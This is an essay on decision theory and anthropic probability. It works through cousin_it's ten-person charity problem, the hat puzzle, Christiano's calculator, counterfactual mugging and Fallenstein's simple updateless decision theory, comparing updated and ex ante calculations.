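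Ruth's $910 still depends on an assumption from the earlier cases, that the other eight deciders on tails say "yea" whenever she does. This is nearly automatic for exact copies, but ten strangers may reason differently. Cousin_it's statement leaves the assumption implicit, and several readers asked about it. It is easiest to accept if the problem has one correct answer and all ten can find it.

### Three players and three hats

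Ordinary evidence can produce a similar conflict under different rules. In *The Puzzle of the Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010) imagine three players who want their group to win as much money as possible. Each player puts on a hat in the dark. A fair lottery has decided independently whether each hat is black or white, so the chance that both colours are present is 3/4. When the light goes on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player always sees two hats of the same colour, and for her the chance that both colours are present is now 1/2.

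Before the light goes on, a bookie sells the group a bet for $3 that pays $4 if the colours are mixed. Afterwards she offers to buy such a bet for $2 from any one willing player. The first price is fair at a probability of 3/4 and the second at 1/2, but if the group accepts both offers, the bookie makes $1 whatever the colours are.

The second offer causes trouble. If every player who sees two matching hats is willing to sell, the group loses $2 when the colours are mixed and gains $2 when they are not. Before the hats are seen, this policy is worth ¾ × (−$2) + ¼ × $2 = −$1. A player who sees two matching hats and updates values the sale at zero. If the bookie raised her price to $2.50, the player would value the sale at 50 cents, but the policy would still lose the group 50 cents on average. The plan and the later estimate would then lead to different acts, as they do for Ruth.

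Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that the player should keep her credence of 1/2 and still refuse to sell at $2. They too consider randomised answers and find that never offering to sell is the only equilibrium in which all three players behave alike. They assume the players can't talk beforehand, so their result doesn't depend on an agreement that a player might later want to break.

A blog post also called *The puzzle of the hats* objects that the bookie deals with only one volunteer. If a player sees two matching hats and volunteers, she is certain to make the sale if the colours are mixed, because nobody else will volunteer, but has only one chance in three if all the hats match. The offer is therefore worth ½ × (−$2) + ⅙ × $2, or about −67 cents, and she can refuse it by ordinary expected-value reasoning. The objection is convincing for the hats, but it doesn't carry over directly to the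 ten-person problem, because the organiser doesn't pick one volunteer from among the deciders, and Ruth's answer counts however many others there are.

### Whether the problem is anthropic after all

Some readers rejected the name "non-anthropic". One argued that decision theory has no place for agents who make no decisions, so it should treat learning that one is not a decider as equivalent to dying. On this view, Ruth's discovery that she is a decider is like discovering that she exists. A second reader thought the problem was mathematically equivalent to one in which the coin determines how many copies of a person there are, and saw no good reason to label the two differently. A third had long suspected that consciousness was irrelevant to what makes anthropic problems confusing. He thought they were about a decision algorithm working out where else in the possible worlds algorithms make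 decisions that match its own. By that definition, the ten-person problem is anthropic as long as the deciders' answers are linked.

Psy-Kosh thought that the green rooms had never really been an anthropic situation, and that the marbles made this clear. *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023) goes further, arguing that there is nothing special about anthropic problems and that people run into the same difficulties in ordinary probability but blame anthropics when copies are involved. The discussion of *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* gives a narrower criterion, that anthropic paradoxes arise only when people treat different positions within one possible world as separate events. The ten-person problem doesn't involve this, because each of its twenty possible results is a different world.

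The comparison with death leaves out that non-deciders, unlike people who don't exist, can have opinions about the coin and the decision. Someone who learns that she is not a decider becomes 90 percent confident of heads. She then values a unanimous "yea" at 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190, and hopes that whoever is deciding will keep to the plan.

Removing the non-deciders can also change what the deciders should believe. Suppose one person makes the plan, and the organiser then replaces her with one copy on heads or nine on tails, all of them deciders. Under SIA, each copy should be 90 percent confident of tails, and the conflict is the same as before. Under SSA, with the copies as the reference class, each should remain at 50 percent. Each copy then values "yea" at $550 and says "nay", as planned. A defender of SSA could therefore treat the copying version as evidence against SIA rather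 than against updating. This response doesn't work for Ruth's case, because her 90 percent comes from an ordinary draw. The structure of the decision may well be the same in both versions, but the conflict in the ten-person version is harder to blame on a theory of self-locating belief.

### What counts as a solution

Cousin_it asked readers which of the two answers is correct, and why. He gave no credit for replying that UDT requires the first answer, or that an agent's later choices should match its plans. Anyone who defended "nay" also had to find the error in the calculation that led to $910.

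UDT recommends "nay" without using the 90 percent. But this shouldn't persuade someone who doubts UDT, because the dispute is about whether to choose by the original odds.

Discarding the 90 percent doesn't explain the error, because it gives the wrong answer on separate bets, as it did in the green rooms. Ape in the coat adds a bet in which every participant guesses how the coin landed and personally wins or loses $10. A decider who guesses "tails" gains $8 on average, so an explanation of the error has to allow for Ruth being right both to bet on tails for herself and to say "nay" for the charity.

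One reader doubted that the kind of error cousin_it wanted existed. He compared this to asking what mistake an agent makes when it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Such an agent may apply its decision theory correctly and still do badly because the theory is flawed. The reply was that counterfactual mugging involves a predictor, whereas the ten-person problem contains none of the devices people normally use to break decision theories, so it was unclear why the standard theory should fail.

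## Explanations of the conflict between the two calculations

Every number that goes into Ruth's $910 is correct, so readers who wanted to defend the plan looked for a mistake in how the calculation combines them. They proposed several explanations, some of which fail when the rules or the other people's behaviour change slightly.

### Counting one donation nine times

Suppose that in the 100 games where the group always says "yea", every decider writes down the full donation after each game. On tails nine people each write down $1,000, and on heads one person writes down $100. The 50 tails games add $450,000 to the records and the 50 heads games add $5,000, so the 500 entries average $910. If the group had always said "nay", every entry would have been $700. "Yea" looks better in these records only because each tails donation appears nine times and each heads donation once.

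One repair, like Bostrom's for the green rooms, is for each decider to claim only her share of the donation. Ruth then values "yea" at

0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110,

and "nay" at

0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

The ratio of 110 to 140 equals the ratio of 550 to 700, and the two ratios would be equal for any payoffs. Ruth's chance of being a decider is proportional to the number of deciders, so updating multiplies the odds of tails by nine. Sharing the donation divides the tails payoff by nine, which cancels the update.

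A rule that always cancels the update will always agree with the plan, so its agreement here is no evidence that the rule is right. Defenders of the rule still have to explain why Ruth should claim only a ninth. If the other eight deciders are going to say "yea", her answer decides whether the payout is $1,000 or nothing, so it would be odd to tell her that only a ninth of the money is at stake.

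Some commenters justified the division by changing the rules so that the organiser splits the donation among the deciders, who each pass their share on to VillageReach. Before the toss, Ruth can then expect to pass on $55 if everybody plans "yea" and $70 if everybody plans "nay". For ten people, that adds up to the original $550 and $700. But Ruth cares about how much the charity gets in total, and has no obvious reason to count only the money she passes on herself.

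A different change of rules does justify dividing by nine. Suppose the organiser collects all the deciders' answers, picks one at random and acts on it. Ruth's answer is certain to be used if the coin lands heads, but has only a one in nine chance of being used if it lands tails. If she says "yea" instead of "nay", she has a 10 percent chance (0.9 × 1/9) of gaining the charity $300 and a 10 percent chance of losing it $600, for an average loss of $30. She can work this out without assuming anything about how the others answer. Under cousin_it's rules, however, the organiser needs all nine answers to agree, so the factor of 1/9 doesn't correspond to any probability.

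Comparing $910 with $700 would be right if the organiser made the stated donation once for every decider. A unanimous "yea" on tails would then bring in $9,000 and a unanimous "nay" $6,300. Before the toss, "yea" would be worth an average of $4,550 and "nay" $3,500, the same ratio as 910 to 700. The ten would plan to say "yea", and Ruth would still want to say it after updating. Updating worked for the separate bets in the green rooms because each additional copy likewise brought an additional bet.

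### Christiano's calculator

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a similar case of double counting. An agent thinks a mathematical statement X is 50 percent likely to be true. It checks X on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, and the calculator displays "true". Somebody offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If the agent is 99 percent confident that X is true, the bet has an expected loss of about $9.

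Now suppose that the universe is so large that N copies of the agent face this choice, and that the agent cares about their total winnings. If X is true, 0.99N copies have seen "true" and will bet as the agent does. If X is false, only 0.01N have. An agent that updates to 99 percent and then follows EDT values accepting at

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N,

so it accepts. With the original odds of 50 percent, the same policy is worth about −$4.50N. The calculator's display has influenced the agent's estimate twice, first through its confidence in X and then through the number of copies that bet. It will accept any odds up to about 9,800 to 1, when the right limit is 99 to 1.

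Christiano gives up the earlier update but keeps the count of copies, because an EDT agent that cares about the total can't avoid it. He thinks there are good arguments for choosing by EDT, but none for applying it to beliefs already conditioned on the agent's observations. One reader defended taking the bet, arguing that the number of copies that join in is a real effect of the decision. That is true, but the agent could have allowed for that effect using the original odds, and it would then have refused the bet.

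If Ruth follows Christiano's advice, she leaves the coin at 50 percent, treats her answer as the answer of every decider, and calculates $550 and $700. The mistake this avoids is slightly different from the calculator agent's. The agent's total winnings depend on the number of copies, so its evidence should count once, but it counts twice. The donation in Ruth's game doesn't grow with the number of deciders, so if her answer determines theirs, her evidence shouldn't affect the comparison at all, but it counts once.

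Someone can still defend the update. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls an EDT agent "updateful" if it maximises ex interim expected utility, the value computed from its beliefs at the time of choice. If Ruth is such an agent and is sure that the other deciders will answer as she does, she says "yea" for $910 and makes no arithmetic mistake. Christiano would answer that she is maximising the wrong quantity. Because the two sides disagree about which quantity to maximise, they would not both recognise double counting as an error.

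### The other deciders' answers

Neal's solution in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* keeps the updated probability but drops the assumption that everyone gives the same answer. Ruth controls only her own answer, so she should consider what it would achieve given what the others will do. The table gives the updated values for cousin_it's version.

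| | Ruth says "yea" | Ruth says "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Any other deciders will say "nay" | $10 | $700 |
| Any other deciders will say "yea" | $910 | $70 |

If the others will say "nay", Ruth's "yea" means no donation on tails and $100 on heads, which is worth $10 on average. If they will say "yea", her "nay" means no donation on tails and $700 on heads, which is worth $70 on average. She does best to match them in both cases, so when everyone gives the same answer, no one gains by switching alone. Ruth can get the $910 only if the others say "yea".

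She would need to be fairly confident that the other eight will say "yea". If each of them does so independently with probability p, her "yea" is worth 10 + 900p⁸ and her "nay" is worth 70 + 630(1 − p)⁸, so "yea" is better only when p is above about 71 percent. After ten people have agreed to say "nay", she has little reason to think that so many have changed their minds. She can therefore believe that tails is 90 percent likely and still keep to the plan.

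One reader compared her to somebody who has arranged to meet a friend at a pizzeria and then notices a better one two blocks away. She goes to the worse one anyway, because she would rather eat with her friend than alone. She still remembers and believes what she saw, but she can't use it because her friend doesn't know about it.

The plan is less secure in the marble version that Neal discusses, where one refusal cancels the bet. A person with a green marble who expects the others to refuse gets nothing whichever answer she gives, so she has no reason either to follow the plan or to depart from it. A comment beneath *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* breaks this tie by assuming that people occasionally make mistakes. If everybody says yes 1 percent of the time, the chance that all the other green holders accept is 1 in 100 when there is one of them, but 1 in 10³⁴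 when there are seventeen. Her acceptance would then matter almost only when most of the marbles are red, so she should refuse. But if everybody says yes 99 percent of the time, the same kind of calculation favours accepting. Occasional mistakes therefore give her a reason to do what the others usually do, which leaves both patterns possible.

Before the toss, all ten people rank a unanimous "nay" first, but Ruth and the other deciders now rank a unanimous "yea" first, so the original conflict returns as a conflict over which pattern to aim for. Causal reasoning allows Ruth to keep to the plan, and an actual agreement gives her a good reason to expect the others to do so. If the ten never had a chance to talk, causal reasoning doesn't settle whether she should use the ranking from before the toss or the one she has now, so something else has to select the pattern.

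Neal accepts the later ranking to some extent. He says that a person with a green marble who found a way to force everybody to accept would be right to use it, for an expected gain of $5.60. But if every person with a green marble had a button that did this, each would estimate that pressing it gains $5.60 if nobody else presses and makes no difference if somebody does. If they all pressed, the group would lose an average of $20.

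Ape in the coat presented Neal with an equivalent variant in which the bet goes ahead if at least one person says yes. Another reader pointed out that the group can do better than always refusing. If each green holder says yes 1 percent of the time, at least one will do so in about 17 percent of games with eighteen green holders, but in only 2 percent of games with two. The group does best when each green holder says yes about 4.5 percent of the time, which is worth $1.09 on average. At that probability, someone who updates and reasons causally is indifferent between yes and no. So Neal's approach still works in this variant if people can randomise independently. Identical copies that can't randomise do best by refusing, yet each would still expect to gain $5.60 by saying yes.

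### What the group learns and what Ruth learns

A third explanation is that the group, not Ruth, makes the decision, and that the group learns nothing about the coin when a decider is asked. The organiser was certain to ask some decider however the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 50 percent, which makes "nay" the better answer.

One commenter tested this idea with an outsider who decides alone. Each of the ten people sits behind a closed door, and each decider holds a rock. If the outsider opens a door at random and sees a rock, she becomes 90 percent confident of tails and should say "yea" for an expected $910. If she sees no rock, she becomes 90 percent confident of heads and should say "nay" for $700, since "yea" has an expected value of only $190. But if the organiser, who knows where the rocks are, leads her to a door with one behind it, she should stay at 50 percent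 and say "nay", because he could have done this whether the coin landed heads or tails.

Ruth's evidence is like that of the outsider who opens a random door, because the organiser might not have picked her. But her power over the outcome is different, as the average donations show.

| | When the person seen, or Ruth, is a decider | When she is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider says "yea" only if she sees a rock | $910 | $700 | $805 |
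| All deciders say "yea" | $910 | $190 | $550 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Each of the middle columns covers half of the games. The outsider gains $210 in one half by acting on her evidence and loses nothing in the other half, where she says "nay". Ruth can't say "nay" in the games where she isn't a decider. Other people answer in those games, and if they reason as she does, they say "yea" and the average donation falls by $510. The $910 is correct for the games in which Ruth decides, but the policy that produces it also affects the games in which she doesn't.

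This explanation seems the most informative, because it accounts for how the outsider and Ruth can have the same evidence but different best policies. It also shows what is odd about the calculation that leads to "yea", in which Ruth assumes that her reasoning determines what all the deciders say but counts its effects only in the games where she is one of them. If her reasoning carries over to other people, it does so even when she has nothing to decide. Otherwise, she should hold their answers fixed, as Neal does.

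Ruth can reply that she knows she is a decider, so the games in which she isn't one are irrelevant to her. Ignoring what one knows is usually a bad idea. The claim that the group learns nothing doesn't quite answer her, because the ten people together know more than she does. If they could compare notes, they could count the deciders and work out how the coin landed. The claim is true only of information they can use in a rule for all deciders. Such a rule can depend on someone being a decider, but that doesn't indicate how the coin landed, since there are deciders either way. Ruth is therefore rejecting the idea of choosing by policy, and no calculation about the coin will refute her.

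*The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* treats the plan and the later estimate as answers to two different questions. Somebody who asks what all the participants should do is reasoning like an outsider, and should use 50 percent. A participant who asks what she herself should do takes the others' answers as given, and should use 90 percent. The conflict arises when she uses the 90 percent from her own question but lets her answer determine what everybody does. A reader replied that a rule against mixing the two perspectives doesn't settle which one she should adopt.

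The author responds that people who stop coordinating may do worse, just as people who each pursue their own interests may do worse than people who cooperate. This response fits participants who want money for themselves. It is harder to apply to Ruth, who both before and after the toss wants the largest donation and has no private interest to pursue.

### Two probabilities for one coin

Ape in the coat reaches a similar verdict from probability theory alone. The argument uses the principle that a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might end up with after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. Ruth has an even chance of being a decider, which takes her to 90 percent for tails, and an even chance of not being one, which takes her to 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, which matches her present probability.

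"A decider" can't raise her probability for tails to 90 percent in the same way. By definition, she always finds that she is a decider, so there is no opposite observation to balance the rise, and her probability has to stay at 50 percent. Ruth and "a decider" are the same woman in this game but not in others. Ape in the coat concludes that Ruth should use 90 percent when she bets her own money on the coin and 50 percent when she answers for the group.

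Neal objected that this gives one person two probabilities for the same event. The reply was that the events are different, because "this person sees green" is not the same as "somebody sees green". This distinction is correct, since under the rules of the game tails has probability 0.9 given that Ruth is a decider and 0.5 given that somebody is. But Ruth knows the more specific fact, and people normally condition on the most specific thing they know.

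*The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* argues that people should use the correct probability to decide which bets to take, whereas under the proposal the bet seems to determine which probability is correct. Ape in the coat has a partial defence, since the bet selects a question without changing the answer to it. In the comments on the 2023 post, Ape in the coat also rejected the idea that probabilities have no meaning without a bet, and insisted that a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of heads whether or not anybody has a stake in it.

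The proposal does worse if the bet stays the same and the other people change. Take the marble version, and suppose that the other nineteen people are certain to accept whenever they hold green. One person, Sam, can choose differently. If his policy is to accept, the group loses an average of $20. If his policy is to refuse, he loses it more:

9/20 × $0 + 1/20 × $12 + 1/20 × $0 − 9/20 × $52 = −$22.80.

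The terms cover, in order, the cases where Sam holds green from the mostly green bucket, red from the mostly green bucket, green from the mostly red bucket, and red from the mostly red bucket. His refusal cancels the bet only when he holds green, and he usually holds green when the bet is a good one, so he should accept. A reader of Neal's post who had argued for refusing conceded the point after Neal went through these cases.

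This is the same joint bet as before, with the same payoffs to the same group. But if Sam draws green and uses 50 percent, he values accepting at −$20 and refusing at $0, so he refuses. If he uses 90 percent, he values accepting at $5.60 and correctly accepts. If he also divides each payoff by the number of green holders, he gets 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2, or −$2, and wrongly refuses. So the kind of bet doesn't determine which probability to use. The 50 percent and the division by nine give the right answer only when the others' answers vary with one's own. An agent that compares its own whole policies can decide Sam's case correctly using the original odds, provided it knows that the others' answers are fixed.

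### Ten people who may not think alike

UDT therefore needs an account of when different people's decisions are linked. The ten people don't meet Dai's 2009 condition of matching outputs on the same input, because their inputs differ. Only Ruth, for example, learns that Ruth is a decider.

Without links, choosing before the toss isn't enough to select "nay". If Ruth chooses only her own policy, she has to take the others' policies as fixed. If they plan "nay", her expected result is $700 for "nay" and $355 for "yea". If they plan "yea", it is $130 for "nay" and $550 for "yea". Matching the others is again best, so both patterns are stable before the toss as well as after it. Comparing $700 with $550 assumes that everybody will give the same answer, as the $910 figure does.

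Doubts about whether the other deciders will answer as Ruth does weaken the case for "yea" first, at least if people who reason differently keep to the plan of saying "nay". Let λ be her probability that the others answer as she does, and suppose that otherwise they say "nay". After updating, "yea" is worth 10 + 900λ dollars to her and "nay" is worth $700, so "yea" looks better only if λ is above about 77 percent.

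The ten also have to start with the same probabilities. Suppose Sam is now one of the ten and thinks the coin is biased, with a 70 percent chance of tails. He values a unanimous "yea" at $730 and a unanimous "nay" at $700, so if he follows UDT and expects the others to do the same, he plans to say "yea". The other nine know the coin is fair and plan to say "nay". The average donation is then $355, even though all ten followed UDT. They can avoid this failure by comparing their beliefs when they meet, but agents that have never met can't do this. A critic of updatelessness has argued more generally that updateless agents may do worse on average because they coordinate badly and stay attached to mistaken priors.

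It is also unclear how different two people's situations can be before their decisions stop being linked. A reply to Christiano illustrates this with two mathematical statements, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being true. Two copies of an agent each try to prove a different one, and each succeeds if its statement is true. A copy that succeeds now puts the probability that both statements are true at 50 percent, and it can bet that they are.

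If the copy considers itself linked to a copy that has proved the other statement, it reasons that two copies will bet if the other statement is true but only one will if it is false, so it will risk up to $2 to win $1. At those odds the two copies lose an average of 50 cents between them. If it considers itself linked only to copies that have proved the same statement, the number of bettors doesn't depend on the other statement, and it correctly accepts only even odds or better. An agent that updates and follows EDT can therefore lose money by misjudging which copies are linked to it, although counting both copies does no harm at the original odds.

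Linked people don't all have to do the same thing. Neal reverses the marble payoffs, so that the group gains $3 for every red marble and loses $1 for every green one if all the green holders accept. If they always accept, the group gains $20 on average. If each accepts with a probability of about 0.955, the average rises to $21.09, because eighteen people are much less likely than two to all accept. Neal uses this against the idea that everybody should act like copies of one person. The example counts against assuming identical acts, but it doesn't rule out that everybody reasons to the same policy, because a policy can include a probability and each person can randomize separately. On Neal's own approach, a person who expects the others to accept at that rate is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and Neal calls it somewhat disappointing that the theory doesn't positively recommend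 the plan.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory allows self-confirming linkings between agents that aren't copies, but the belief "we will all answer alike" is confirmed whether the deciders all say "yea" or all say "nay". The theory gives "nay" because it uses an outsider's probabilities. Someone on the forum complained that this only reproduced UDT's answer without explaining why the usual calculation fails. A defender of the theory suggested that standard decision theory may not be able to handle identical agents and common policies.

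In his 2009 reply to Hanson, Dai wrote that UDT seemed to handle every case of time inconsistency with one agent, but that what UDT agents do in games with several players was still an open question. He thought the main thing missing was a theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out), which an agent could use to infer how its decisions correlate with those of other agents.

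The game of cheating and punishment from that exchange shows why updateless choice is harder with several players. If the punisher chooses a policy without updating on whether the other player has cheated, the two are in effect choosing at the same time. "Never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" are then both equilibria. Game theorists often rule out the first by requiring each player's plan to be best from every point in the game onwards, including after the cheating, when punishing only costs money. An updateless player rejects that requirement. Dai acknowledged that this left more possible outcomes and that he didn't know what should replace the requirement.

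The ten-person problem is easier than this because the players want the same thing and agree before the toss on which joint plan is best. If each can count on the others to look for that plan, they will all find "nay". UDT doesn't justify that confidence for people whose reasoning is only roughly similar, and Dai still listed the links between human decisions as an open problem in 2023. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses a different kind of trust. It studies several versions of UDT and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. This work bears on whether Ruth will still follow her own plan when she gets to her room, but she also needs to know whether nine other people have made the same plan.

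## Counterfactual mugging and the link between the two tests

In the ten-person problem, Ruth has to consider whether nine other people will keep to the plan. Counterfactual mugging has only one player, so that concern doesn't arise, but it again involves a predictor. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), about five months before Dai proposed UDT. The predictor, Omega, tells a woman named Clara that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Clara knows that Omega is honest and can predict what she would do. She will never meet it again, and paying will gain her nothing.

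Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If Clara had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 to somebody else if she refused. But she first hears of it after the toss, so only her own reasoning can make her pay. Nesov also rules out one consolation. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a result that didn't happen here may happen in another branch of reality. He stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost all the branches, so there is hardly a Clara anywhere who receives the $10,000.

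According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, while UDT pays. Paying causes nothing good, and it isn't good news either, because Clara already knows the coin landed tails. But in Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent can't see into the opaque box, so one-boxing can still be good news.

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* offered a more everyday case. A company sells a hundred tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000. When two tickets are left and no one has won, its van comes to a man's house while he is out. His neighbour Bob buys one of the two for him, it loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Readers who replied thought the man should pay, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But Bob is a friend who spent his own money, and nothing suggests he would have withheld the prize if the man were someone who wouldn't repay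 him. Omega has spent nothing and Clara owes it nothing, so the case for paying Omega has to rest on the expected gain of $4,950 alone.

Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, had thought of a similar problem by 2007. In it, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin only to someone who would have given a beggar a penny. On any one day the penny seems wasted, but generous travellers grow rich over a year. Repetition makes giving much easier to accept, but Nesov's version excludes it.

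In another variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on the other side. Someone who would pay on both sides ends up $9,900 richer either way, and someone who would refuse on both gets nothing. An agent that cares only about what actually happens may still pay if it knows that it would decide the same way on both sides, because its own payment is then evidence that the prize is coming. It can be less sure that its decisions would match if Omega asks for $200 on one side and $100 on the other. So although the variant looks like a strong argument for caring about the other side of the coin, it doesn't prove that Clara should pay when no prize can follow.

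### The predictor as a simulator

Nesov leaves open how Omega predicts. Suppose that on heads it runs a simulation of Clara, tells the simulation that the coin landed tails, and gives the real Clara $10,000 if the simulation hands over its simulated $100. Exactly one person hears the request however the coin lands, the real Clara on tails and the simulated one on heads. When Clara hears it, she can't tell whether she is the real one or the simulation.

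SIA gives her a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class contains only people who hear the request. If it also contains the real Clara who is waiting outside on heads, the answer is 1/3. A causal reasoner who wants the real Clara to have as much money as possible should pay if her credence s in being the simulation satisfies

10,000s > 100(1 − s),

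which means any s above 1/101. With s at 1/2, the expected gain is $4,950, the same as the ex ante value. Clara has updated and used CDT, and she pays all the same, much as the CDT agent took one box when it thought that it might be Omega's simulation.

This redescription changes the problem slightly. The simulated Clara is told that the coin landed tails when it landed heads, which doesn't fit well with an Omega that never misleads anyone. Clara is also now unsure how the coin landed, which she knows in Nesov's version, and the causal argument depends on her doubt.

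She is now in much the same position as the boxed AI's keeper, except that a simulated Clara decides how much money somebody else will get, whereas the keeper's copies decide their own fate. She therefore has a reason to pay only if she cares about the woman outside. If she cares only about herself, whoever she is, then paying gains her nothing if she is the simulation and costs her $100 if she is not, so she refuses whatever her credence that she is the simulation. If that credence is 1/2, she should pay if a dollar for the woman outside matters to her more than a hundredth as much as a dollar of her own. If Omega offered $101 instead of $10,000, the other woman's dollar would have to matter about 99 percent as much.

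The prediction must also involve a simulation so similar to Clara that she could be the simulation. Omega might instead predict her choice from her letters or from general facts about her character. One commenter on the forum felt able to predict confidently from Yudkowsky's writings that he would pay. If Omega predicts in this way, nobody hears the request when the coin lands heads. If Clara hears it, she can therefore be sure that the coin landed tails, and under CDT she refuses. Under UDT she still pays, because all that matters is that the prediction depends on what she would do.

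One could keep the causal argument by counting anything that predicts Clara well enough as an instance of Clara. One participant in a LessWrong discussion found this attractive because it would let a single theory cover both decisions and self-locating belief. Another objected that it makes decision theory depend on a controversial view of consciousness. The objection seems right, since a short profile of Clara's habits might predict her answer well enough, and it is hard to believe she should wonder whether she is the profile.

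Even with real simulations, Clara needs more than the right credence to choose well. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and gives only $100 on heads, so a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average, and suppose it runs two simulations on heads. Under SIA, Clara is 2/3 confident that she is one of them. If she believes that her answer alone secures the $100, she values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101, or $33, and she pays. If Omega follows the answer of one simulation chosen at random, her answer is worth only $50 on heads, so she values paying at about −33 cents and refuses. If Omega requires both simulations to pay, each does control the full $100 as long as the other pays. Paying is then a bad equilibrium, because the policy still loses money on average but no copy can do better by changing its answer alone.

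A woman can still expect to gain by paying when the simulation is heavily outnumbered. Suppose a million identical women play on the same toss, and on heads Omega runs one simulation and applies its answer to all of them. Each woman who hears the request assigns a probability of about one in a million to being the simulation. But if the simulation agrees to pay, the group wins $10 billion, so a woman who values everybody's winnings still expects to gain about $9,900 by paying.

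### A formula for both problems

Counterfactual mugging resembles simulated boxing when the predictor works by simulating the agent. It resembles the ten-person problem if the agent has some chance of hearing the request whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Take a fair coin and an offer that the agent can accept or reject. Accepting changes the outcome by x on heads and by y on tails. Omega puts the question to the agent with probability a on heads and b on tails. If it doesn't ask her, it does what she would have said, or it asks somebody who reasons as she does. (Here the agent is more likely to hear the question on heads, the reverse of Nesov's labels.) The ex ante value of a policy of accepting is

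½x + ½y,

so she should adopt that policy if x + y is positive. If she waits for the question and then updates, her probability of heads is a/(a + b), and she values accepting at

(ax + by)/(a + b).

She therefore accepts if ax + by is positive. The two calculations can disagree because the chances a and b affect only the second.

Let x = −1, y = 5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The policy is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 5 = 2, but the updated agent values accepting at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4. In general, if accepting brings a loss on heads and a gain on tails, the policy is worth adopting when the gain is larger than the loss. The updated agent accepts only when the gain is more than a/b times the loss. The policy and the updated agent's choice therefore conflict whenever the ratio of gain to loss is between 1 and a/b.

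In the table, the agent "accepts" by doing what the plan requires. For Ruth this means saying "nay", which gives up $300 on the side where she is more likely to be a decider and saves $600 on the other.

| Problem | Cost on the likelier side | Gain on the other side | Gain divided by cost | Ratio the updated agent requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people: say "nay" | $300 | $600 | 2 | 9 |
| Green rooms: refuse the offer | $12 | $52 | 4.3 | 9 |
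| The example above | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | $100 | $10,000 | 100 | No ratio is enough |

The problem becomes counterfactual mugging as a goes to 1 and b goes to 0. With Nesov's payoffs, a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the updated agent still pays, because 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 is $1. With a = 0.999 and b = 0.001, it values paying at −$89.90 and refuses. When b reaches 0, it gives the prize no weight. The ex ante value of paying is $4,950 in every case.

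Anyone who says "nay" in Ruth's place *because* that policy has the highest ex ante value is therefore under some pressure to pay Omega. It would be odd to follow the policy when b is one in a million and abandon it when b is zero, since the reason for following it never depended on b. Neal's approach gives another reason to say "nay", which is that Ruth takes the other deciders' answers as given and does best to match them. Clara has nobody to match, so someone who accepts Neal's explanation can consistently keep Ruth's promise and refuse to pay Omega.

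In the ten-person problem, somebody always answers on the less likely side, and Ruth has to hope that this person reasons as she does. In the limit, which is counterfactual mugging, nobody answers on that side, and Omega's prediction takes that person's place. The prediction needn't be very accurate. If Omega is right with probability q about both payers and refusers, paying is the better policy when 5,000(2q − 1) is more than 50, which means q is above 50.5 percent.

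### People who exist only in a calculation

Benja Fallenstein set out a simple model of such problems in *SUDT* (2014), short for "simple updateless decision theory". The model consists of

- a set Ω of possible worlds, with a prior probability for each;
- a set of situations in which the agent might have to decide, where a situation includes everything the agent then knows and remembers;
- a set of available acts for each situation, so that a policy π picks one act in every situation;
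- a set of outcomes, and a function o(ω, π) that gives the outcome of following π in world ω;
- a utility function u over outcomes.

The agent chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of u(o(ω, π)), using the prior probabilities. One reader pointed out that this seems to require every chance event to happen before the agent acts, because the worlds are fixed independently of what it does.

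In Fallenstein's higher-stakes version of counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads, and it lands heads. If the agent chooses H, Omega creates an AI that benefits humanity. If the agent chooses T, Omega destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted what the agent would choose on heads, then destroyed the world if it predicted H and created the AI if it predicted T. The problem has two possible worlds, one situation, two acts and two outcomes, with utilities of, say, 1 and 0. A policy of choosing H has an expected utility of 0.001, and a policy of choosing T has 0.999. Under SUDT, the agent therefore chooses T, knowing that the coin landed heads and that the world will end.

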